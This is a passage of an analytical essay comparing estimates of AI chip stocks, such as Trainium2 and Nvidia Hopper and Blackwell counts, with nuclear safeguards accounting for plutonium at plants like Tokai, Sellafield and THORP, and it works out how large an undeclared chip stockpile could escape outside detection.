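You and colleagues gave a "plausible range" of 2 to 3 million for this estimate rather than a 90% interval. Epoch AI also noted in its database that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. The disclosed figure was 30% below the bottom of the range. If the range had been a 90% interval, σ would have been about 300,000, and the error of 1.1 million would have been 3.6σ.

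The estimate took the number of Trainium2 chips at two large data centers built for the AI company Anthropic (about 1.3 million) and divided it by those sites' assumed share of all Trainium2s (about half). Epoch AI now thinks the two sites held about 1.03 million at the end of 2025, or 74% of Amazon's total. The site count was therefore too high by a factor of 1.26 and the share too low by a factor of 1.42. Both mistakes raised the estimate, and together they account for the whole error. Amazon says Anthropic's models run on more than one million Trainium2 chips, which also suggests a share well above half.

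Morgan Stanley had already made a better estimate. It used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be made in 2025, or up to 1.4 million if Amazon used the packaging meant for its next chip. You et al. knew of the forecast but thought it was too low, because the data centers seemed to hold so many chips. Epoch AI's revised figure for 2025 is 1.1 million. Its newer model based on the data centers gives a total stock of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. This interval contains Amazon's figure, but Epoch AI published the model after Amazon disclosed that figure.

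Nvidia's chief executive disclosed in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's database has no interval for either total, but it gives the 5th and 95th percentiles for each quarter. The table combines the quarterly percentiles in the two ways used earlier for ChinaTalk's ranges.

| Chip, through October 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | 90% interval, independent errors | 90% interval, fully correlated errors | Nvidia's figure |
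|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 2.39 to 2.71 million | 2.17 to 2.97 million | 3 million |
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4.08 to 4.57 million | 3.64 to 5.09 million | 4 million |

Nvidia's figure falls just outside even the wider Blackwell interval. Rounding might explain this, since Nvidia reported 6 million dies, with two per chip. If it rounded to the nearest million dies, the true number of chips could be as low as 2.75 million. But Epoch AI points out that the head of a listed company would more likely round down than up.

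For Hopper, only the wider interval contains 4 million. In both cases, strongly correlated errors fit the disclosure better, as expected given the shared price assumptions.

The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had already used Nvidia's figure to adjust the model. After Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made prices too high, the Hopper count came out above Nvidia's figure, so it raised its price assumptions to bring the count down. The Blackwell estimate also came after the disclosure, but Epoch AI chose not to adjust that estimate to match.

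The errors for the two generations partly cancel, so the combined estimate is 6.84 million chips, 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving about $8 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the Hopper estimate to 4 million and add roughly 215,000 Blackwells, closing about half of the Blackwell gap. In computing power, the combined estimate is 7% too low, because it undercounts Blackwells and each one is worth about 2.5 H100e.

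The number of unsold H20s provides a check on Epoch AI's estimate of production costs. Epoch AI divided Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-off by its estimate of what the chip costs to make, which gave the figure of 600,000 to 700,000 unsold chips mentioned earlier. Outside reports gave the same range, which supports a production cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. The check would be partly circular if those reports had also worked from Nvidia's write-off. Epoch AI published no separate 90% interval to check.

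Two of the three ranges that can be checked missed the disclosed figure. Three independent, well-calibrated 90% intervals would miss at least twice only about 3% of the time, which suggests that ranges of this kind are too narrow. However, the sample is too small to calculate a reliable correction, and the Trainium2 range was not a formal 90% interval.

### Widening the interval when sources disagree

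If two sources disagree by more than their stated errors allow, the analyst should first check that they count the same thing. For example, part of the dispute over Huawei's output may come from differences in what the sources counted. If the definitions match, at least one stated error is too small, and averaging the sources without correcting the errors will make the result look more precise than it is.

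For example, estimates of Trainium2 production in 2025 conflict. The data center method gave 2.0 million chips, with a σ of about 0.25 million if the original range is read as a 90% interval. Morgan Stanley's figures have a midpoint of 1.25 million and, read the same way, a σ of about 0.10 million. The difference between the two estimates gives a χ² of 7.8 with one degree of freedom, which random errors would exceed only about once in 200 trials.

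One remedy multiplies the standard error of the weighted average by a scale factor:

scale factor = √(χ² ÷ (n − 1))

With two sources, the factor is √7.8, or 2.8. Applying it widens the interval but doesn't move the center, which stays close to the source with the smaller stated error. This adjustment makes sense if all the sources understated their errors by about the same proportion.

Another remedy adds the same extra variance, τ², to each source until χ² falls to n − 1. For two independent sources:

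τ² = ((difference between the sources)² − σ₁² − σ₂²) ÷ 2

Here τ is about 0.5 million chips, much larger than either stated error, so the two sources get nearly equal weight and the center moves toward their midpoint. This weighting is the better choice when each method probably has its own unknown bias.

A mixture is also possible, but it hardly extends beyond the sources' own ranges. The table compares all of these with the unwidened average.

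| Method | Central estimate (million chips) | 90% interval (million chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average with the stated errors | 1.35 | 1.20 to 1.51 |
| Weighted average with the scale factor | 1.35 | 0.93 to 1.78 |
| Extra variance added to each source | 1.59 | 0.98 to 2.20 |
| Mixture with equal weights | 1.47 | 1.12 to 2.32 |

The revised figure of 1.1 million lies outside the unwidened interval, inside both widened ones, and just below the lower end of the mixture interval. With only two sources, χ² is a very rough guide to how much widening is needed, so an analyst should report more than one of these intervals.

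The scale factor should never be used to narrow an interval. When sources agree more closely than their stated errors imply, χ² is less than n − 1 and the scale factor is below one. The stated errors may be too large, but the sources may also share an error that comparing them can't reveal. ChinaTalk's two central estimates are nearly identical, so the formula would shrink their combined interval almost to nothing.

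## How nuclear plants test for missing material

Nuclear reprocessing plants face the same problem with far better data. They dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb. The operator can sample and analyze the material at each key step, and inspectors can repeat many of the measurements. Yet at a large plant, the measurement errors over a year can still be many times the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

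### Closing the books

The operator divides the plant into several areas and keeps a separate account for each. Spent fuel enters the first area as whole assemblies, which are easy to count, but their plutonium content is only calculated from how the reactor ran. The first accurate measurement comes after workers cut up and dissolve the fuel, according to *Systems Analysis of hiRX for Improved Reprocessing Safeguards* (Cipiti, Flores and Havrilla, 2012), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. The solution collects in an input tank, and the operator multiplies its volume by the plutonium concentration in a sample. Most of the separation takes place between this tank and a second one, where the operator measures the purified plutonium.

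Once a year, the operator cleans out the equipment and measures everything still inside. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines the material unaccounted for (MUF) as:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg, ships 7,420 kg and ends with 240 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg, an apparent loss. A negative MUF is an apparent gain. If nothing is missing and the errors are random, apparent gains and losses are equally likely.

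Where material comes as countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero and investigates anything else. For liquids and powders it expects a nonzero MUF, because every measurement has an error. Some plutonium also stays behind in pipes, pumps and evaporators, or leaves in waste that is hard to measure. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the operator of a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, missed the plutonium in undissolved fuel particles because it filtered samples before analyzing them. AI chips are countable items, so inspectors with full access could insist on a residual of zero. An analyst who has to infer the number of chips from revenue or wafers faces measurement error, much like someone measuring the material in a tank.

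### What inspectors aim to detect

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. In the 1970s, the agency's advisers recommended a detection probability of 90% to 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). The IAEA's 2001 glossary set a goal of detecting the sudden removal of separated plutonium within one month, but allowed more time in states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material.

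These figures were never binding. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that the advisers called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. He also considers them too lax, with 8 kg about eight times too high and a month too long because the IAEA itself estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days.

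The IAEA (2022) has since published a new edition of the glossary that puts more emphasis on assessing each state as a whole. The significant quantity is still 8 kg, but the glossary now gives 1% as an example false alarm rate. It lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common low, medium and high detection probabilities for sampling, and inspectors set performance targets for each state.

### The smallest loss a balance can reveal

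The false alarm rate and the detection probability together determine how large a loss must be for inspectors to detect it reliably. Let σ be the standard error of the MUF, and suppose the errors follow a bell curve.

If nothing is missing, the MUF varies around zero. It exceeds 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so inspectors who accept a 5% false alarm rate set their alarm at that level. If someone removes an amount L, the MUF varies around L instead. A loss exactly equal to the alarm level would therefore set off the alarm only half the time. To set it off 95% of the time, L has to be another 1.645σ higher:

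smallest detectable loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

This is also the width of a 90% interval.

The IAEA's standard for the error of a plutonium reprocessing balance is 1% of the material processed, a value dating from the 1970s. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied it to the large plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. According to Lyman, with annual accounting a loss would have to reach 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could detect it with 95% probability. This figure implies that the plant would process about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, with a σ of about 75 kg.

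The test would sometimes detect smaller losses. A loss of 123 kg would have an even chance of setting off the alarm, but a loss of 8 kg would have only about a 6% chance, barely above the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing was missing.

The next table shows how the smallest detectable loss depends on the two rates, with σ at 75 kg.

| False alarm rate | Detection probability | Smallest detectable loss | At σ = 75 kg |
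|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 2.49σ | 187 kg |
| 5% | 90% | 2.93σ | 219 kg |
| 5% | 95% | 3.29σ | 247 kg |
| 1% | 90% | 3.61σ | 271 kg |
| 1% | 95% | 3.97σ | 298 kg |

Lyman argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms to improve its chance of detecting a real diversion. At Rokkasho this would not have helped much, because even with a false alarm every five years on average, the smallest detectable loss would have been 187 kg. Alarm levels used in practice can allow fewer false alarms than the 5% rule. Burr and colleagues describe levels between 2σ and 3σ, and at 3σ a loss would have to reach about 350 kg for a 95% chance of detection.

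The main difficulty is the size of the plant, because a 1% error grows with the amount processed while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The Karlsruhe plant produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year, so by the same rule its smallest detectable loss would have been about 10 kg, close to the goal of 8 kg. To reach that goal at Rokkasho, σ would have to be about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of a year's plutonium.

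The IAEA once had a second, looser goal for large plants, based on what their instruments could realistically detect. Lyman notes that the agency's revised 1991 criteria omitted it. Some people saw this as a move to stricter standards, but Lyman suggests it could also have been a way to hide how little the accounting could detect.

### Why systematic error dominates

Miller doesn't split the 1% into random and systematic error. For the usual instrument at the input tank, the IAEA's target values are 0.8% for random error and 0.5% for systematic error, according to Cipiti and colleagues. The random error is larger in any one measurement, but it has little effect over a year.

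Suppose a plant processes 7,500 kg a year in 400 equal batches (the number of batches is illustrative). Each batch then holds 18.75 kg, and a random error of 0.8% is 0.15 kg. The total of independent errors grows with the square root of the number of batches, so the random error for the year is 0.15 × √400, or 3 kg. The systematic error is the same 0.5% in every batch, so it adds up to 0.5% of 7,500 kg, or 37.5 kg.

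The table shows what different improvements would achieve, counting only errors at the input tank.

| Change | Random error | Systematic error | Total σ | Smallest detectable loss (3.29σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 kg | 37.5 kg | 37.6 kg | 124 kg |
| Twice as many batches, each half the size | 2.1 kg | 37.5 kg | 37.6 kg | 124 kg |
| Random error halved | 1.5 kg | 37.5 kg | 37.5 kg | 123 kg |
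| Systematic error halved | 3.0 kg | 18.8 kg | 19.0 kg | 62 kg |
| New, independent calibration every month | 3.0 kg | 10.8 kg | 11.2 kg | 37 kg |

Monthly calibration helps most because it turns one error for the year into twelve that partly cancel. This works only if each calibration brings a new error. If the operator calibrates against the same reference sample every time, any error in that sample is repeated in all twelve months.

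Measurements at the output tank add their own error. With the target values for that tank, 0.3% random and 0.3% systematic error, σ for the two tanks together is about 44 kg, or 0.6% of the plutonium processed, if their errors are independent. The smallest detectable loss is then about 144 kg, or 18 significant quantities. This estimate excludes errors in measuring the waste and the inventory. It is consistent with Cochran, who puts the differences in reprocessing plants' accounts at about 0.5% to 1% of the material they process.

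If both instruments read high for the same reason, part of the error cancels, because the operator subtracts shipments from receipts.

### Balances every month or every shift

An annual balance is also too slow for a one-month goal. Operators therefore use near-real-time accounting, in which they estimate the inventory and calculate the MUF while the plant runs. Without a clean-out, some plutonium is in equipment that nobody can sample. Cipiti and colleagues assume that operators can estimate the contents of the separation columns only to within about 10%.

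Ehinger and Johnson describe how hard this was at Tokai, an older Japanese plant. Researchers began studying the method there in 1978, but it came into use only in 1991. Each month, the operator had to declare all the material in a flowing process as of a single moment, and inspectors had to check it soon afterward. A major problem was that the operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement errors. Without them, inspectors don't know σ and can't tell how large a MUF should set off an alarm.

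Suppose Rokkasho drew up a balance every month, with a 1% error on the month's 625 kg. Ignoring inventory errors, σ would be 6.25 kg and the smallest detectable loss in any one month would be about 21 kg. But if the monthly errors are independent and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a plant with no losses would still have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Keeping the yearly rate at 5% would require raising the alarm level to 2.63σ, which would increase the smallest detectable monthly loss to about 27 kg.

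That is much better than 247 kg, but only for plutonium that disappears within a single month. Someone who removed the same 27 kg evenly over a year would add only 2.25 kg to each month's MUF, about a third of σ.

Inspectors can look for slow losses by adding up the monthly figures. Most inventory errors cancel in this sum, because one month's closing inventory is the next month's opening inventory, but the errors in receipts and shipments remain. If those errors are independent from month to month, σ for the year is about 22 kg. If they are systematic, σ is 75 kg, the same as in the annual balance, so the monthly balances make a slow loss no easier to detect.

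Page's test is a compromise between testing each balance separately and adding them all up. It keeps a running score that starts at zero, and inspectors update the score after each balance:

new score = old score + MUF ÷ σ − k, or zero if the result is negative

The allowance k stops small errors from building up, and the test raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit h. The table applies the test to a total loss of 5σ, where σ is the standard error of a single balance. It uses illustrative settings of k = 0.5 and h = 4 and ignores measurement errors.

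| How the loss occurs | Final score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5σ in one balance | 4.5 | yes |
| 1σ in each of 5 balances | 2.5 | no |
| 0.5σ in each of 10 balances | 0 | no |

With real measurement errors, the slow losses would sometimes set off the alarm by chance. A smaller k makes the test more sensitive to slow losses, but it also causes more false alarms unless the limit h is raised.

No choice of settings can fully separate a small, steady loss from a small, steady measurement bias. Inspectors could subtract the plant's average past MUF to remove the bias. But if the diversion began before they calculated the average, they would subtract the diverted plutonium too. A sudden loss is easier to recognize because a constant bias wouldn't cause a sudden jump in MUF.

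### A simulation of better instruments

Cipiti and colleagues used a computer model of a reprocessing plant to estimate the benefit of better instruments. The model calculated a plutonium balance every eight hours and applied a simplified Page's test. In each run, it drew a new random error for every measurement, but drew each instrument's systematic error once and kept it for the whole run.

The study compared three sets of instruments. The first used existing methods, with the 0.8% and 0.5% errors at the input tank. The second used an X-ray technique called hiRX at the input and output tanks, where the study assumed it would reduce both kinds of error to 0.1%. The third also used hiRX at two tanks in between, where the error with existing methods was 2%. The error in estimates for the separation columns stayed at 10% in all three.

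In every case, someone removed a total of 8 kg of plutonium. Only the rate differed, from 3% of the flow over about four days to 0.25% over 50 days. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the alarm sounded.

| Share of flow removed | Duration | Existing instruments | hiRX at input and output | hiRX at two more tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 hours | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 150 hours | 71% | 100% | 100% |
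| 1% | 300 hours | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 600 hours | 24% | 65% | 98% |
| 0.25% | 1,200 hours | 21% | 33% | 75% |

With existing instruments, spreading the removal over 25 days instead of four reduced the chance of detection from 92% to 24%. The further drop to 21% is within the sampling error of 100 runs. Going slowly still helped with the better instruments, but a state would have had to take at least three times as long to have the same chance of escaping detection.

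When nothing was missing, the alarm sounded in only 3% of 1,600-hour runs with existing instruments and 4% with hiRX at the input and output. The false alarm rate over a year of operation would be higher, because a year is several times longer than these runs.

The simulated plant processes 2,000 tonnes of fuel a year, compared with 800 at Rokkasho. Cipiti and colleagues expect a smaller plant to have the same detection rates when the same share of the flow is removed, but removing 8 kg would take proportionally longer. At Rokkasho's size, the 1% case would last about a month, and existing instruments would have a 39% chance of detecting it, far below the 90% to 95% that the IAEA's advisers recommended.

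The results for hiRX assume a 0.1% error, which its developers expected but had not yet demonstrated in a plant. Even that error would be too large for an annual balance. A systematic error of 0.1% at each of the two tanks gives a σ of about 11 kg for 7,500 kg of plutonium, and a smallest detectable loss of about 35 kg. Someone who took 8 kg over the year would have about a four in five chance of going unnoticed.

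### False records, seals and cameras

All these tests assume that the operator's records are honest. A state that wanted to divert plutonium could keep accurate records and hope that measurement error hid the loss. It could also record plutonium as waste to lower the MUF, if nobody checked the waste. Or it could empty some containers and keep listing them as full. The account would then balance, and inspectors would discover the loss only by measuring the containers.

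They usually measure a random sample. The IAEA calculates its size as:

containers to check = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and d is the fewest containers someone would have to empty to get 8 kg. If a store has 400 containers with 2 kg each, d is 4. Inspectors have to check 176 containers for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, or 64 for a 50% chance. But a state could instead take 20 g from every container. Any sample would then include a tampered container, but the inspectors' instruments would have to detect a 1% difference, and systematic error would again limit what they could find.

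The IAEA considers accounting fundamental but, because of its limits, backs it up with seals, cameras and process monitoring. At Rokkasho, inspectors have their own gauges on the 12 most important process vessels and share the operator's system on 80 others, so a secret transfer of solution could show up as an unexplained change in level. Between 1988 and 1992, a forum of more than 50 experts from five countries and two international bodies recommended this kind of combination for large plants, according to Ehinger and Johnson.

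An older study published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, also suggests that plant design matters. It found that inspectors could meet the goals for detecting slow diversion at a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year only if the plant had certain design features. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg would need further measures.

The accuracy of seals and cameras doesn't depend on how much plutonium the plant processes, so a seal protects a full storeroom as well as it protects a single container. However, the probability of catching a diversion is much harder to calculate for a camera than for a mass balance. Monitoring also works only on routes that inspectors know about, and Ehinger and Johnson report that checking every relevant design feature at Rokkasho was impossible. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure the material again to find out whether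 any is missing.

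## What happened when plutonium balances did not close

Plutonium plants have several times reported gaps much larger than the 8 kg significant quantity. The table lists four cases, two from Japan and two from Britain. Inspectors did not conclude that someone had taken plutonium in any of these cases, but two of the gaps remained unresolved for years.

| Plant | Gap | Significant quantities | Main cause | From first warning to settlement |
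|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai, fuel production | 69 kg | 9 | powder stuck in equipment | about 8 years |
| Tokai, reprocessing | 206 kg, later 59 kg | 26, later 7 | plutonium in liquid waste | about 5 years |
| Sellafield, yearly audit | 29.6 kg | 4 | officials cited normal accounting error | never publicly traced |
| Sellafield, THORP | about 160 kg | 20 | leaking pipe | about 5 weeks |

### Powder stuck in equipment at Tokai

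The fuel plant at Tokai, which opened in 1988, turned plutonium powder into reactor fuel inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves. Powder clings to machinery and collects in cracks. *A Measurement Method of Holdup in Glove Boxes of the PFPF* (Takahashi, Seya and Hirata, 1990), written by the operator's engineers, reports that a complete clean-out was hardly practical because the equipment was difficult to take apart. The operator and Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, therefore built detectors to measure the powder in place.

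By 1994 the gap had reached about 69 kg, according to Lyman. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that the operator had expected about 1.5 kg in each of the 17 gloveboxes, but three of them held 43 kg. Japanese officials insisted that they knew where the plutonium was, but they could not prove it with detectors that had an error of about 15%. If that was the standard error, the gloveboxes could have held 17 kg less than measured, enough to hide the loss of two significant quantities. Ruling out a loss of 8 kg with 95% confidence would have required an error below 7%. Repeating the measurement would have helped little, because part of the error was systematic.

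The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the powder and analyze it in a laboratory. The operator resisted until May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, made the gap public. The operator then shut the plant, recovered the powder and announced in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kg, which could still be more than one significant quantity. The work cost $100 million, but that included new gloveboxes, so settling the question cost less than the total.

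In 2008, experts at a French plant in Cadarache expected to find 8 kg of plutonium powder in its gloveboxes. As workers took the boxes apart, the estimate rose to 22 kg and then to nearly 39 kg, according to *CEA*, an article from ITER, the neighboring fusion project.

### Plutonium that bypassed the input tank

At the Tokai reprocessing plant, the gap was between the plutonium that reactor operators calculated they had sent and the amount the plant measured in its input tank. This gap, called a shipper-receiver difference, arose before the plant's own mass balance began. In January 2003, Japan announced that the cumulative difference since 1977 was 206 kg, or about 3% of the plutonium processed.

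Two months later the government cut the figure to 59 kg. Japan's science ministry (2003), in *東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, explained where the other 147 kg had gone:

- 106 kg had flowed into the liquid waste tanks with rinse water from a filter, bypassing the input tank.
- 29 kg had decayed between leaving the reactor and reaching the input tank, a loss that the accounts had ignored until 1994.
- 12 kg had stuck to pieces of the fuel's metal casing, where a new neutron detector measured it.

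The IAEA and Japan had agreed in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks, and by 1998 the results differed from the operator's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The ministry expressed regret that the correction took so long.

Nobody found the remaining 59 kg. The ministry considered this gap reasonable because it was 0.9% of the plutonium processed, within the errors of the measurements and reactor calculations, and the IAEA agreed. Seals, cameras and inspections also supported the agency's conclusion that nobody had diverted plutonium. Lyman questions how the ministry could give such precise figures for plutonium in waste and casing, both of which are hard to measure. An error of 8% in the 106 kg would exceed a significant quantity.

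### The Sellafield audit

In February 2005, Britain's annual audit showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield. The Irish Times' *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK* reported that the government called this an auditing issue that involved no actual material. The news site edie put the gap at around 0.5% of the plutonium processed, compared with an international standard of 1%.

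These percentages imply that Sellafield processed about 5.9 tonnes, with a standard error of about 59 kg. If nothing was missing, chance alone would produce an apparent loss of at least 29.6 kg about 31% of the time. If someone had taken 29.6 kg, an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate would have sounded only about one time in eight. The audit therefore provided very little evidence for or against a theft of that size.

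Earlier results offer some support for the innocent explanation. Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, lists plutonium differences at Sellafield of +24.1 kg and +20.2 kg for two years in the late 1970s. If the signs mean what they do in British accounts today, these were apparent gains, which would have to be measurement or accounting errors. But the site had also shown a loss of 19 kg the year before the 29.6 kg loss, according to *Sellafield ‘lost’ 30kg of plutonium*. Two losses in a row could come from a calibration error that affected both years or from a slow diversion.

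A year later, the European Commission formally warned the site's operator about its accounting and reporting. The 29.6 kg gap did not directly prompt the warning. A spokesman told edie that Sellafield had sent information late and failed to report technical changes. *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) explicitly made no finding that material had been lost or diverted.

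### The leak at THORP

THORP was a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield. When the audit came out, the operator called the plant's statistical controls the most advanced in the world. Less than three months later, the public learned that a broken pipe had spilled about 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed steel-lined cell.

Sources disagree about how much plutonium the liquid contained. Lyman gives 190 kg, along with 19 tonnes of uranium. The British safety regulator found around 160 kg in about 22 tonnes of fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. The regulator's figure is probably better because it comes from a full investigation, while Lyman wrote only five months after the discovery. At the plant's usual 250 grams of uranium per liter, the liquid's 83 cubic meters would hold about 21 tonnes, between the two uranium figures, so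 the volume doesn't show which source is right.

The leak began before August 28, 2004, and lasted about eight months. Staff did not act on several warnings from equipment in the cell. The sump, a basin in the floor that collects spills, should have contained only dilute acid, but samples taken in August, November and February contained uranium. The sump's level gauge had also set off its low alarm more than 100 times, and it was stuck when the liquid rose.

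The accounts finally led to the discovery. THORP staff calculated a shipper-receiver difference for each campaign, a batch of fuel from one customer, and normally expected it to stay within 0.45% either way. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the operator's inquiry, the result for a campaign in summer 2004 was slightly above this limit, at 0.59%. On March 17, 2005, the next campaign showed a difference of 3%, nearly seven times the limit. Staff assumed someone had made a mistake in the complex calculation, and the plant kept running. In mid-April, final figures for the other two campaigns came in at 3.9% and 9%. Managers then ordered a camera inspection, which found the liquid on April 20.

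Better measurements would not have saved those five weeks. A 3% difference was already far outside the normal range, but staff did not believe that a new plant with welded pipes could leak that much, according to the US Department of Energy bulletin *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). Better accounting could have shortened the earlier delay, since the campaign with the 3% difference had ended on January 29, almost seven weeks before anyone saw the result. In 2001, the operator and European inspectors had described THORP's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. Lyman calls that claim a bluff and finds no sign that the inspectors noticed the leak any sooner than the operator did.

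### How people settled the gaps

At THORP and at both Tokai plants, the statistics showed that something was wrong, but people had to open equipment, sample tanks or send in a camera to find out what, because the same shortfall could have come from a leak, a faulty detector or a theft. The Sellafield audit did not end with a physical cause being found, because the gap was within the normal error and did not point to any particular tank or pipe.

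Sometimes inspectors cannot measure material accurately until the operator changes it. Tokai also held scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap was so impure that measurements had errors of 10% to 50%. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year program in which the operator would make the scrap more uniform, so that laboratory samples would represent the whole.

Lyman criticizes the IAEA for its reluctance to treat unresolved gaps as violations, which let some remain open for years. In the agency's defense, the traced gaps all had innocent causes, so an early accusation over any of them would have been false, but inspectors could not have known this in advance. Officials had known about the powder in the Tokai gloveboxes since 1988, and publicity forced a clean-out only six years later. The same delay would have given a state that was diverting plutonium six years to continue.

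An unresolved gap can also damage trust in the inspectors. North Korea was in a dispute with the IAEA over its own plutonium when it used the Tokai case to accuse the agency of double standards, in a letter circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994* (1994). The letter relied on press reports and gave no evidence of diversion, but the agency had no measurement precise enough to refute it.

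Japan's much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has yet to test these methods in full commercial operation. Japan recovered no new plutonium from spent fuel in 2025, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association. CNIC's *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025), compiled by a Japanese antinuclear group, lists about 3.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at Rokkasho, an amount that has hardly changed. More than nine-tenths of it is oxide, and oxide in closed containers is much easier to track than plutonium flowing through a plant.

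### Chips compared with plutonium

Anyone with access can count chips, which, unlike plutonium, do not stick to pipes, decay or dissolve. If an inspector finds 9,900 chips where the records list 10,000, exactly 100 are missing. But counting the boxes in a data center does not show which chips are inside, just as counting spent fuel assemblies does not show what they contain. If a state declared H20s but installed H100s, the count would be right, but the computing power would be nearly seven times the declared amount.

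Analysts without access estimate chip stocks much less precisely than nuclear inspectors measure plutonium. Instruments inside reprocessing plants measure the plutonium in dissolved fuel with an error of about 0.6%, according to Cipiti and colleagues. ChinaTalk's estimate of the chip stock inside China has an error of about 23%, even if the errors in its entries are independent. The original gap at the Tokai reprocessing plant was 3% of the plutonium processed. A 3% gap in China's chip stock would be about 54,000 H100e, which is far too small to detect with an outside estimate.

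Accepting a gap because it lies within the normal error is therefore much riskier for chips than for plutonium. Japan and the IAEA accepted a 59 kg plutonium gap partly on those grounds. With chips, the same reasoning would mean accepting a gap of about 400,000 H100e, one standard error of ChinaTalk's estimate. Outside analysts also have no equivalent of opening a glovebox to look for missing material, and a state hiding chips has no reason to disclose anything.

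Even perfect measurements at the input tank would have missed the 106 kg in the waste, because that material bypassed the tank. Chip estimates can have the same problem. Customs data miss HBM that enters China attached to decoy processors, and a ceiling based on HBM doesn't account for Huawei's use of slower memory. Before interpreting a residual, an analyst should list every route around each point of measurement.

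Chip inspectors with some access to data centers could also copy the way nuclear laboratories find systematic errors. The laboratories measure every batch at the input tank with a quick method and check about a tenth of the samples with mass spectrometry, which can have an error below 0.1% but takes too much work to use every time. Inspectors could likewise count the chips exactly at a few randomly chosen data centers and use the results to correct their estimates for the rest. The early Trainium2 estimate was too high partly because it overstated the number of chips at two sites, the kind of error inspectors could find by counting. They would learn nothing from these counts about sites the state had not declared.

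The delays at THORP and Tokai suggest that a chip agreement should specify in advance how large a gap triggers an inspection and how soon the state must allow it. Refusing access or failing to keep proper records should itself be a violation, because inspectors can prove either one without proving that chips are missing. Access rights matter even more between rivals, who may not cooperate openly. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards considered open cooperation among the IAEA, Japan and the operator the most important factor in its success, and Lyman warns that even the most sophisticated system would probably fail without it.

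## How large an undeclared stockpile could go unnoticed

An undeclared stockpile is made up of chips that a state holds but does not declare. Outsiders can look for one by subtracting the declared number from their own estimate of the stock and checking whether the gap is too large to be explained by estimation error. Nuclear inspectors test a plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) in much the same way, so similar arithmetic gives the smallest stockpile that outsiders could reliably detect.

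### The detection limit

Let σ be the standard error of the outside estimate, and suppose its errors follow a bell curve. Inspectors who accept 5% false alarms raise the alarm whenever the declaration falls below the lower end of their 90% interval. As with plutonium, a state has to hide 3.29σ, the full width of that interval, before the alarm sounds 95% of the time:

smallest detectable stockpile = upper end of the 90% interval − lower end

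An undeclared stockpile could go unnoticed if it is no larger than the width of the estimate's interval. A state could declare the number of chips at the bottom of the interval and hold the number at the top, since both are consistent with the estimate.

The table applies the rule to ChinaTalk's figures and to a hypothetical estimate that is accurate to within 5%.

| What outsiders estimate | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Smallest detectable stockpile (H100e) | Share of central estimate |
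|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock inside China, independent errors | 1.82 million | 1.38 to 2.74 million | 1.36 million | 75% |
| Stock inside China, fully correlated errors | 1.82 million | 1.15 to 3.02 million | 1.87 million | 103% |
| China's domestic output only | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 540,000 | 60% |
| Stock inside China, known to ±5% | 1.82 million | 1.73 to 1.91 million | 180,000 | 10% |

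Smaller stockpiles would sometimes trigger the alarm too. If the errors are independent, a hidden stockpile of 680,000 H100e would have a 50% chance of triggering it, and one of 340,000 would have about a 20% chance.

A declaration of about 1.36 million H100e, which would leave out every smuggled chip, would barely trigger the alarm if the errors are independent and would not trigger it if their correlation is 0.5.

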